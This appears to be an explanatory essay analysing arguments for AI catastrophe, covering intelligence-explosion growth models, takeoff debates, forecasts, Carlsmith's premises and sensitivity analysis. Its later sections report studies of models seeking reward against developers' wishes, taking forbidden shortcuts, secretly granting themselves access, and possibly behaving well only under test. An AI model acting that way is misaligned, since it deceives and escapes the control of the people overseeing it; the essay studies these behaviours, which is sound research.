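For capability to become infinite in a limited time, infinitely many rounds of improvement have to fit into that time, and their gains have to add up without limit. Rounds of 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, each half as long as the last, would fit because their total never passes 24 months. Rounds of 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12/n for the nth round) don't shrink fast enough, because their total eventually passes any number. The condition on gains is much easier to meet. With the halving rounds, capability would become infinite within 24 months even if every round added the same amount.

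Suppose each round doubles capability, measured as software efficiency so that "doubles" has a clear meaning. The first round takes 12 months, and each later round takes half as long as the one before. The last column shows what happens if no round can be shorter than three months.

| Rounds completed | Capability | Months taken, no minimum | Months taken, three-month minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
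| 1 | 2 times | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 8 times | 21 | 21 |
| 5 | 32 times | 23.3 | 27 |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 24.0 | 42 |
| 20 | about a million times | 24.0 | 72 |

The two cases are identical for the first 21 months. Without a minimum, the tenth round takes 17 hours, and all the later rounds together take another 17 hours. With the minimum, capability then doubles every three months, which is still a sixteenfold increase every year.

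How short a round of improvement can get depends on what it involves. In Ord's examples, which range from decades to seconds, designing a successor to the most advanced chip-making technology takes the longest, and rewriting the software that surrounds a model and lets it use tools is the quickest. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, takes months. The quickest rounds change only a small part of the system, so their gains probably run out unless the rest improves too. Eth and Davidson accept that training a system from scratch takes months but think there may be ways around this, such as AI systems continuing to make training faster. Ord expects those speedups to reach a limit as well.

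Experiments may also set a minimum on how long progress takes. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, simulated agents that make discoveries by testing hypotheses. When each test took 100 times as long, even an agent that always chose the best available hypothesis took about 95 times as long to finish. This result nearly follows from the simulation's assumption that intelligence affects which test an agent runs but not how long the test takes. The assumption is reasonable for experiments that require growing cells but less so for software, and Luuk grants that purely digital work allows much faster trial and error.

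### Where the rise might stop

Ord lists six kinds of ceiling:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would need experiments, could lose an unfair game and might be unable to predict a chaotic system.
- **Resources.** The solar system has only one star, and expanding beyond it would be slow.
- **Hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows.
- **Algorithms.** The best possible neural network may be far worse than the best possible software of some other kind.
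- **Training data.** Nobody has written down much of what people know, so a system might have no way to learn certain skills.
- **The starting system.** Progress may stall earlier because of some limitation in the AI that began the process.

Discussions of an intelligence explosion sometimes assume that only the first of these six ceilings would stop it, and then describe the resulting system as all-knowing or perfectly rational. That description depends on the unstated premise that the system wouldn't reach any of the other five ceilings first. Someone who argues that a superintelligence would foresee every human countermeasure probably relies on the same premise.

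Sceptics can make the opposite mistake. Benthall (2017) argues in *Don't Fear the Reaper* that an AI can't improve its predictions very far by modifying itself, because its calculations can't be better than perfect or faster than its hardware allows, and it has to get new data from the outside world. These limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that they are close to the human level. A system that reached them in a large data centre might still predict far better than any person.

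Early measurements can't reveal the ceiling either. A standard equation for growth that levels off is:

dA/dt = kA × (1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. When A is 1, a ceiling of 1,000 makes growth 0.1% slower than it would be with no ceiling, and a ceiling of a million makes it 0.0001% slower. Measurements of AI progress are much too rough to tell these apart.

### Checking Bostrom's curve

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a growth curve that sets no minimum time for a round of improvement and no upper limit on intelligence. As Thorstad reports it, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.9 months, and goes to infinity at month 18.

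In Bostrom's model, intelligence rises at a rate equal to the effort put into improving a system divided by the system's resistance to improvement. On this curve, the system's own effort grows in proportion to its intelligence, I, and its resistance falls as 1/I. If the system supplied all the effort, the equation would be dI/dt = kI². But a curve that follows this equation and reaches infinity at 18 months first doubles at 9 months, not 7.5.

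The figures work if people also keep contributing a constant amount of effort, c, as they do in Benthall's version of the model:

dI/dt = I × (c + I)

If people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months, and the system contributes as much as they do at the start, its intelligence doubles after 7.47 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level after 17.97 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad's figures are therefore right, apart from rounding.

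The end of the curve depends on improvements taking effect without delay. Intelligence goes from a thousand times its starting level to infinity in about 19 hours, although training a new model takes months. If the same process runs in three-month rounds, and the gain in each round depends on the system's intelligence at the start, intelligence is only six times its starting level after 18 months. It passes a thousand times that level in month 30. This fixed delay removes the infinity but postpones the thousandfold increase by only a year.

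The curve also depends on resistance falling as intelligence rises. Benthall shows that if resistance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is roughly linear and there is no explosion.

### What speed adds to the argument

Suppose that, in the table of rounds, clear warning signs appear when capability reaches 128 times its starting level, and AI systems can seize power at 1,024 times. People then have nine months to respond if rounds can't be shorter than three months, but five days if the length of rounds keeps halving. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that rapid progress would leave no time for long deliberation or slow trial and error.

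Faster progress also makes a small lead more valuable. A company three months ahead of its rival has systems 1.2 times as capable if capability doubles every year, and eight times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom argues that the first project to go through an intelligence explosion could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. But the lead keeps growing only while the leader keeps improving, so a low ceiling on capability would let rivals catch up.

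Engineers usually make a technology safe by learning from its early failures. Ord points out that large jumps in capability between releases would remove the chance to learn from systems of intermediate power. A single AI system with bad goals might also corrupt all its successors.

Thorstad argues that arguments for catastrophe that don't assume an intelligence explosion, such as Carlsmith's, need more support, because slower progress gives other groups time to compete for power and society time to react, and the systems may have less extreme abilities. Thorstad adds that a more distant threat is less urgent, but a slower rise doesn't have to start later. Progress also doesn't have to keep accelerating to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster and the speed-up then stopped growing, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the earlier pace.

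### Sudden or gradual

In 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated the speed of takeoff, the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Yudkowsky held that year, as Luuk quotes him, that self-improvement past a critical point "reaches superintelligence on a timescale of weeks or less". Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues later published the debate as a book.

Hanson agrees that machines will eventually surpass people at nearly every mental task and might greatly accelerate economic growth, but he doubts that one small project could go in a few weeks from being weaker than a single person to overpowering the world. In a 2014 post on his blog, Overcoming Bias, he argues that intelligence consists of many separate skills, so there is no one place to improve it. He compares the idea to someone in the year 1000 imagining that a blacksmith would forge "industry" and wave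 it in the town square as a weapon. Hanson also argues that better software helps everyone who writes software. A project could keep its advances secret, but then it would lose the income from selling them.

Feedback can also be very weak at first. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter on takeoff, gives the example of Google making web searches 10% faster. If its staff spend 0.5% of their working hours searching, they save only 0.05% of their time. The guide says Hanson asked why the explosion argument doesn't apply to other tools that help to improve themselves, such as the computer systems the inventor Douglas Engelbart proposed. Yudkowsky's answer is in the title of a chapter in their debate, "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive".

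Later events count against both positions. Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might rival human abilities "in centuries". General-purpose models have since gained many skills from the same training, which suggests that improving intelligence doesn't require separate work on every skill. But the leading models come from large companies that sell access to them, not from a small secret project. Those models have also stayed fairly close in ability. On Epoch AI's index of cyber abilities, Claude Mythos Preview was only about four months ahead of GPT-5.5.

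Yudkowsky had a similar dispute with Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Christiano expects AI to change the economy visibly, for example by driving cars, well before anyone builds a superintelligence. Yudkowsky replies that governments may take longer to allow driverless cars than the few years this would give them. An AI system planning to take power would also have a reason to hide its abilities until it could win. Gradual progress therefore gives useful warning only if people can see what the systems can do and act in time.

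Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, has criticised the classic arguments for relying on a discontinuity, a jump from fairly ordinary AI to an overwhelmingly capable system. If capability rises in smaller steps, developers should encounter milder versions of dangerous behaviour first and learn to correct them. This objection is stronger against Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's early arguments than against Carlsmith's, which doesn't depend on a jump. The objection also assumes that the mild failures will resemble the catastrophic ones closely enough for the same corrections to work.

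### Forecasts of the pace

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimate about a 60% chance that such an explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into one.

These chances depend partly on how much room software has to improve. Davidson estimated this by asking various people how far efficiency could rise above the human brain's. He accepted, in reply to a comment, that this ceiling is much more uncertain than the model allows, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely.

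The best-known forecast of a fast takeoff is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) in which AI goes from full automation of coding to superintelligence during 2027. They considered that year the most likely, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

FutureSearch (2025), which co-wrote the forecast of when AI would surpass human programmers, expected this to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. titotal, a pseudonymous blogger, objected to the forecast's mathematics, including a curve on which each doubling of METR's time horizon takes 10% less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months, the curve reaches infinity after 40 months, whether the horizon starts at one minute or one year. The 10% is an assumption about future growth, and it affects the result more than the current level of AI does.

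The forecasters have since revised their dates in both directions. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the previous model, largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

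*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. This was partly because measured progress had been faster. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought full automation would require from three years to one, because he found Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, considered it unclear whether any finite time horizon corresponds to full automation. They now prefer to extrapolate from how much AI speeds up programmers.

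In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly AI that a company would rather have than the world's best human researchers working without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. They based the change in their forecast on METR's assessment of Anthropic, which by their calculation puts the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. That calculation relies on METR's guess about AI's share of the speed-up, which Tadepalli considers too high. Even if such AI arrives in 2027, that won't show how short later rounds can become or how high capability can go.

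### Measurements that would tell the cases apart

Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on problems with checkable answers. Growth rates alone aren't enough to show whether capability would become infinite. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after. The usual equation suggests that it will become infinite, but the growth rate could keep rising by 10 percentage points a month without that ever happening.

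| Measurement | Sign of a sudden rise | Sign of a more gradual one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time from one model to the successor it helps to build | Falls from months to weeks to days | Settles at a minimum, such as three months |
| Gain per round on a fixed set of tasks | Holds up as rounds get shorter | Shrinks as rounds get shorter |
| Time spent waiting for training and experiments | Falls as fast as the rest of the round | Stays the same while other work speeds up |
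| The leader's advantage over its closest rival | Grows with each round | Stays the same or shrinks |

Even a small amount of waiting time can limit how fast the whole process goes. If a tenth of a 12-month round is waiting that nobody can shorten, every round will take at least about five weeks, however fast the AI systems work.

Release dates are easier to find than generation times, but they can mislead. A company that used to release one large improvement every six months might switch to a small one every month without making faster progress. It might also keep its best model for internal research, and public releases could then slow while research accelerated. A useful report would therefore include internal models and identify which earlier model helped build each one.

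A limited series of such reports can't rule out a later acceleration, since a new training method might remove a delay that had looked fixed. But if rounds kept taking about three months while the AI systems doing the research became many times more capable, that would be good evidence that the loop has a minimum length.

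## Removing premises one at a time

RAND's test for a plan's assumptions also works on arguments. We deny one premise, keep the others, and see whether the conclusion fails, becomes less likely, or survives because a different argument supports it. For example, if AI developers' reports showed that no intelligence explosion was coming, the argument for a sudden takeover by a single system would lose most of its support. Carlsmith's argument could still hold because it doesn't depend on an explosion.

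When a premise is removed, it's important to say what would be true instead. "There won't be an intelligence explosion" could mean that AI keeps improving at its present pace, or that it stops improving next year. Carlsmith's argument still holds if AI improves steadily, but it probably wouldn't if AI stopped improving permanently.

### Chains and routes

A traveller who has to catch a train, then a ferry, then a bus is relying on a chain. If each has a 90% chance of running, independently of the others, the traveller has a 73% chance of arriving. Someone who could make the whole journey by train, by ferry or by bus has three routes, and fails to arrive only if all three are cancelled, which has a 0.1% chance. In general:

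chain: p₁ × p₂ × p₃

routes: 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃)

Cancelling the ferry strands the traveller who needs all three. The traveller who needs only one still has a 99% chance of arriving.

The case for AI catastrophe combines the two structures. It contains several routes, each a chain, and the chains share some links. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that people build very capable AI, and that if they do, each of three routes to catastrophe has an independent 10% chance. The total risk is about 14%. Ruling out one route lowers it to 9.5%, while ruling out very capable AI lowers it to zero. So a critic who refutes the intelligence explosion and concludes that AI is safe relies on the unstated premise that no other route exists.

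### What Carlsmith's argument needs without an explosion

Carlsmith also doesn't assume that AI will improve faster than past trends suggest, or that one group will end up far ahead of everyone else.

Slower progress gives people more time to notice problems, so the argument must assume that they will still fail to correct them. Carlsmith expects "warning shots", early failures in which weaker systems lie or break out of test environments, but gives several reasons why these might not be enough. Developers may fix only the behaviour they see. For example, penalising a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies that people would detect. More capable systems will also be better at predicting what people will catch, so the warnings could become rarer while the problem remains. Some developers may also go ahead despite the danger. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, which is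 still unsolved even though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896.

Nate Soares of MIRI is more pessimistic. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he calls the coronavirus a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and bets that the world won't prepare properly for the next one. Carlsmith replies that Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters, produced strong reactions against nuclear power. These examples conflict, so the premise that people will fail to respond is plausible but far from established.

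### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that needs neither a sudden jump in capability nor AI systems that coordinate to seize power. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI systems can do nearly all the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human workers and managers will lose to companies that don't. A government funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grow rich from AI can also spend money to influence policy, which makes it harder for people to protect their position through politics. In the worst case, people can no longer afford land, energy or food.

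Gradual loss of control doesn't require anyone to plan it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional, with no single agent or defining event behind it. Preventing it would therefore depend heavily on managing how society uses AI and making sure people's needs are met.

This route has demanding premises of its own, including that institutions serve people mainly because they need people's work. Pensioners seem to be a counterexample, since they do little paid work but politicians compete for their votes. A defender can answer that pensioners live in countries that still depend on younger workers. There has never been a country where hardly anyone's work mattered, so we can't settle the question from history.

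Another premise is that people won't organise effectively to keep their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the process, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also react to what they expect. A healthy bank can fail because its customers expect it to, and workers who expect AI to take their jobs may organise before it does.

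Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but expect economic pressure to wear it down, so the disagreement is about whether resistance would work. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict and sudden changes of direction, but conflict doesn't guarantee that people will keep control.

People might also stay rich while losing influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues would count that as an enormous loss of human potential. Someone who cares only about living standards might disagree, so the argument also needs a value premise.

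### Deliberate misuse

People could also use AI to cause a catastrophe on purpose, for example with cyberattacks or new biological weapons. This could happen even if AI systems don't have bad goals, and a perfectly obedient system could make it easier. But there must be people who want to do enormous harm, and they must gain access to a capable system, get past its safeguards, obtain whatever materials they need and act before anyone stops them.

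An argument that misuse is an existential risk also has to explain why the harm would be large enough to be permanent. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be one of the worst events in history, but humanity would probably recover.

| Route | Needs an intelligence explosion? | Needs AI that seeks power? | What else it needs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sudden takeover | Usually | Yes | Very short rounds of improvement and a high ceiling |
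| Carlsmith's argument | No | Yes | People who miss the warnings or fail to act on them |
| Gradual loss of influence | No | No | Institutions that stop serving people once they no longer need their work |
| Misuse | No | No | Attackers who get past safeguards and defences |

### Whether AI systems pursue goals consistently

The two routes in the table that need power-seeking rely on three premises about goals: AI systems will pursue goals consistently, those goals will differ from ours, and the systems will find it worthwhile to gain power over people. Denying any one of these premises blocks both routes, but not the routes through gradual loss of influence and misuse.

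Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested consistency by giving models the same task many times, usually at least thirty. They divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

A model's error is all bias if it gives the same wrong answer every time, and mostly variance if its wrong answers keep changing. Hägele and colleagues found that variance made up a larger share of error as models reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models in one family were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest. The researchers therefore expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

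This is some evidence against the premise, but varied errors can also come from a lack of skill, as when an archer aims at the same target every time and misses in different directions. More capable systems are supposed to gain that skill. Hägele and colleagues also found that combining several attempts made the results more consistent, so a group of copies might be steadier than one. The leading models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025.

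### Whether their goals differ from ours

The orthogonality thesis implies only that an AI system's goals *could* differ from ours. We now have some direct evidence about whether training makes them differ. Developers often train a model by having an automatic grader score its work. A model whose goal is to do what its developers intend will behave identically to one whose goal is a high score, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

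In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and another copy on documents with those preferences reversed. They then gave each copy a task it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

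| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly did whatever it believed the grader wanted, even against the wishes of the company's leaders. This supports the premise that training can produce goals its developers didn't intend. But the tested versions weren't the finished product, and Højmark and colleagues stress that a model may seek reward in some situations and not in others. Wanting a high score is also very different from wanting control of the world, and an argument from one to the other needs the further premise that a capable system would seize the grading process, or something like it, if it could.

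### Whether they seek power

The argument requires AI systems not just to find power useful, but to pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Thorstad adds that slightly wrong goals wouldn't be enough to cause this. For example, a system that cares a little too much about people drinking green tea has no strong reason to overthrow anyone.

Two sets of tests from 2026 are relevant to a weaker claim, that AI systems will sometimes break rules or take power because it is useful. In *Instrumental Choices*, by Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), ten models did office-style computer tasks that offered a useful, usually forbidden shortcut. In one task, a team was running out of cloud-computing credits and the model could take some from another team without approval. The models took such shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the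 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none.

The models took forbidden shortcuts in 4 of 210 runs when the permitted method was open and in 37 of 210 when it was blocked. Telling them that success was critical made no difference. The models therefore seem to respond to what is useful for the task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, but Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence of coherent planning against users. In a small follow-up with the Gemini models, a simple reminder of the policy cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4.

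*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) put seven leading models in charge of a simulated computer system and looked for power-seeking actions, such as a model secretly giving itself permanent access. It estimates that the models sought power in 0% to about 5% of cases, depending on the model. The method detected power-seeking every time models were explicitly told to seek power, so the low figures probably don't come from a faulty detector.

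These results count against the idea that today's models grab power whenever they can. They are much weaker evidence about systems capable of taking over, because a model gains almost nothing from a little extra access to a test computer. A system capable of taking over might also recognise a test and behave well in it. Anyone who is reassured about such systems by the low rates is assuming that models will behave the same way as their abilities and the stakes rise.

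### Carlsmith's six probabilities

Denying a premise completely is a blunt test, because most people only doubt it to some degree. Carlsmith's original estimates from 2021 allow smaller changes, because they give each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Probability | Total if this premise were certain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People can build capable, planning systems that understand power, at a bearable cost | 65% | 7.9% |
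| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 6.4% |
| Safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 40% | 12.8% |
| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The total is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5.1%

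Denying any one of the six premises reduces this total to zero, so by the removal test they all matter equally. Smaller changes have different effects depending on the premise. Lowering one of the 40% premises to 10% reduces the total to 1.3%, and raising it to 80% increases the total to 10.3%. Moving the last premise from 95% to 90% or 99% changes the total only slightly, to 4.9% or 5.4%.

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, without saying which premises had changed. Assigning 100% to each of the first two premises would almost account for the increase, bringing the total to 9.9%. The spread of AI agents since then is a reason to raise the probability of the second premise in particular.

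But changing one number at a time can mislead. Someone who learns that safe systems are much harder to build than they thought should probably also expect regaining control after a failure to be harder. If the probability of the third premise rises to 80% and that of the fifth to 60%, the overall probability is 15.4%.

Carlsmith points out that the total is also a lower bound. A laboratory might, for example, build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The risks from gradual loss of influence and from misuse would have to be added separately.

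### Whether multiplying makes the risk look too small

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave each a 50% chance, which made the total about 2%. Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, written after Trump had passed the first four stages, uses this forecast to illustrate three mistakes:

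- **Forgetting to update.** A candidate who has won four stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so the later stages should get higher probabilities. By Silver's figures, Trump then had a 25% chance of passing the last two. Prediction markets gave him 74%.
- **Leaving out other routes.** The outcome may not need every stage on the list.
- **Preferring moderate numbers.** People hesitate to give any stage 95%, so adding stages pushes the total towards zero.

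Soares applies this to Carlsmith's argument. Someone who gives each of n steps about 50% to look reasonably uncertain will end up with a total near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Soares's own estimates give 77% for a three-step version of the argument and 69% for the six-step version. He hadn't changed his mind between the two estimates, so even someone who knew about the problem got a lower total by using more steps.

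This shows how the method can go wrong, but it doesn't show that Carlsmith's figures are wrong. Carlsmith replies to Soares that some claims really do require many things to happen. For example, winning the lottery and then getting struck by lightning while a shark eats you is just as unlikely as multiplication suggests. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project multiplied the probabilities of stages all the time.

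### When a good story hides its steps

The opposite mistake is to judge a detailed story as a whole and overlook how many things it requires. Yudkowsky's *Burdensome Details* describes an experiment in which 68% of participants thought President Reagan was more likely to both support unwed mothers and cut funding for local governments than to support unwed mothers. Two events together can't be more likely than one of them, because whenever both happen, that one happens too. The extra detail made the prediction easier to believe even though it lowered the probability.

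A vivid account of an AI that deceives its developers, copies itself onto other computers and builds a weapon can have the same effect, as can a reassuring account in which developers notice the danger, governments agree on rules and everyone follows them. Carlsmith warns that stating an argument with very few premises may hide how much it requires.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman wrote in 1974, in a passage quoted by the website Farnam Street, that people tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and to underestimate the chance that at least one of them will. They start from the probability of a single event and don't adjust it enough. This is compatible with Yudkowsky's complaint, because people may overestimate the probability of a whole chain when they judge it by feel and still underestimate it when they assign a cautious number to every link and multiply.

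### Guarding against both mistakes

A good start is to apply the removal test to every step on the list. If the outcome could still happen without a step, the list isn't a true chain, and the total probability has to include routes that bypass that step. When a story seems convincing as a whole, it helps to write out its steps before estimating how likely each one is.

The next check is whether the steps share a common cause. Suppose three steps towards catastrophe each have a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all three is 12.5%. But suppose the world is equally likely to be careless, which makes each step 90% likely, or careful, which makes each 10% likely. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all three is now 36.5%. It's therefore better to estimate the chance of a careless world separately than to rely on remembering to account for it at every step.

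It also helps to repeat the estimate with fewer steps and to ask other people for theirs. Carlsmith's three-step version still gives about 5%, and *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects probability estimates from outside reviewers, including superforecasters.

The final test is to write the opposite outcome as a chain too. In an example from Soares, with numbers that are not his own, humanity survives until 2070 only if it has at least twenty years to prepare (50%), the technical problem is fairly easy (75%) and the research culture is competent (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival, whereas Carlsmith's chain seems to leave about 95%, and nobody can consistently accept both figures.

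The removal test helps explain the gap. As Carlsmith points out in his reply to Soares, humanity might survive with less than twenty years to prepare, or with a less competent research culture. If humanity has a 30% chance of surviving when at least one of the three conditions fails, its overall chance is 0.225 + 0.775 × 0.3, or about 46%. Dropping the premise that survival needs all three conditions doubles the estimate, even though the conditions and their probabilities are unchanged.

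## Measuring which uncertain premise matters most

The removal test can't rank Carlsmith's six premises, because his argument needs all of them. But research on one necessary premise might nearly settle a conclusion, while research on another might leave people as unsure as before. Sensitivity analysis can tell such premises apart. Analysts give every uncertain input of an argument or model a range, vary all the inputs together, and work out how much of the uncertainty about the conclusion comes from each.

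### Varying every input at once

Suppose a traveller's train leaves in 20 minutes. The walk to the station takes 10 to 12 minutes and the ticket queue takes 0 to 20, with every value in each range equally likely. A computer can draw a random time for the walk and another for the queue, add them, and record whether the traveller catches the train. A Monte Carlo simulation repeats this thousands of times. Here the traveller catches the train in about 45% of draws.

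If the traveller phones ahead and learns how long the queue will take, that almost settles whether they will catch the train. They will catch it if the queue takes less than 8 minutes and miss it if it takes more than 10. Learning the exact length of the walk hardly helps, because whatever it is, their chance of catching the train is between 40% and 50%.

Variance puts numbers on this difference. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, it is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the outcome is certain. The first-order Sobol index of an input is the share of the variance that we expect to disappear if we learn that input exactly and stay uncertain about the others:

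S = 1 − (average variance left after learning the input) / (variance now)

The index is about 93% for the queue and less than 1% for the walk.

### Two premises that are equally necessary

The same calculation works for an argument. Suppose a conclusion is true if and only if two independent premises, A and B, are both true. If A has a 50% chance of being true and B has a 90% chance, the conclusion has a 45% chance.

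1. The variance now is 0.45 × 0.55 = 0.2475.
2. If we learn that A is true, the conclusion has a 90% chance and a variance of 0.09. If we learn that A is false, the conclusion is certainly false and the variance is zero. The average is 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.045.
3. If we learn that B is true, the conclusion has a 50% chance and a variance of 0.25. If B is false, the variance is again zero. The average is 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225.

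Learning whether A is true therefore removes 1 − 0.045/0.2475, or about 82%, of the variance, and learning whether B is true removes about 9%. The conclusion needs both premises, but by this measure A is nine times as useful to investigate. If we measure uncertainty in bits, as for the value of information, the reductions are 76% and 9%.

These indices depend on the probabilities a person assigns to the premises. Someone who gives A a 90% chance and B a 50% chance gets the opposite ranking, so two people can agree about an argument's structure and still have good reasons to investigate different premises.

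The two indices add up to 91%. The other 9% of the uncertainty disappears only when we know whether each premise is true, and in a longer chain this shared part can be most of the total. If we treat Carlsmith's six premises as independent, the two at 40% have indices of about 8% each, and all six add up to only 24%. Low indices in a long chain mean that learning whether any one premise is true is unlikely to settle the matter, not that the premises are unimportant.

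### Two conditions for a software intelligence explosion

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli applies this method to the premise that AI research can accelerate itself. Many models of that process treat research labour as a single quantity. Tadepalli objects that, in these models, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

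Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Doing a task better counts as higher efficiency, because in the model one excellent attempt is equivalent to several adequate ones.

A self-sustaining explosion needs AI both to do more of the tasks and to become more efficient at them. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and becomes a thousand times as efficient at them. People still have to do the other 10%, and since the tasks depend on one another, that work limits the speed of the whole project. Suppose instead that AI learns to do 99% of the tasks but becomes no more efficient. The same computing power has to cover more tasks, so total AI labour doesn't grow.

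The two conditions are:

efficiency returns = g_E / g_R > 1

capability returns = (k × s × g_H) / ((1 − σ) × g_R) > 1

Here g_E is the growth rate of efficiency and g_R is the growth rate of research labour. Their ratio is the returns to research, r, except that Tadepalli mainly measures the efficiency of running AI systems, not of training them.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizon, which grows at the rate g_H. A share of that growth, s, comes from better software, and the rest from more computing power for training. k describes how quickly tasks become rarer as they get longer. At the central estimate of k, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. A hundred hours of such work would shrink to about 40 after one doubling, 16 after two,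 and 7 after three.

The last term, σ, measures how well extra work on one research task makes up for too little work on another. In Whitfill and Wu's model, σ instead measured how well labour and computing power for experiments make up for shortages of each other. If σ is zero, nothing makes up for a neglected task, and halving the share of work that only people can do doubles the amount of research they can keep up with. At the central estimate of 0.61, halving that share raises that amount almost sixfold.

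### Six inputs and 200,000 draws

The growth rates in the table are natural logarithms per year, so 0.92 means that efficiency multiplies by about 2.5 each year.

| Input | Central value | Range | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency growth, g_E | 0.92 | 0.42–2.02 | Four estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance falls |
| Research labour growth, g_R | 0.86 | 0.64–1.15 | Staff numbers at OpenAI and other AI companies since late 2022 |
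| Time-horizon growth, g_H | 1.93 | 1.57–2.36 | METR's tests, in which the horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023 |
| Software's share of that growth, s | 0.46 | 0.31–0.71 | Software progress compared with growth in training compute |
| Rarity of long tasks, k | 1.31 | 0.52–1.87 | The time skilled people took on 96 of METR's tasks |
| Substitution between tasks, σ | 0.61 | 0–0.83 | The value in an Epoch AI model of automation, since nobody has measured it directly |

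At the central values, the efficiency returns are 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. Each doubling of research therefore makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain an explosion requires. The capability returns are 3.45, well above the threshold. But the 95% intervals are wide, from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability, so either condition could fail.

Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of the six inputs. Both conditions held in 49% of them, which count as explosions in the model. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37%, only the capability condition failed in 7%, and both failed in another 7%.

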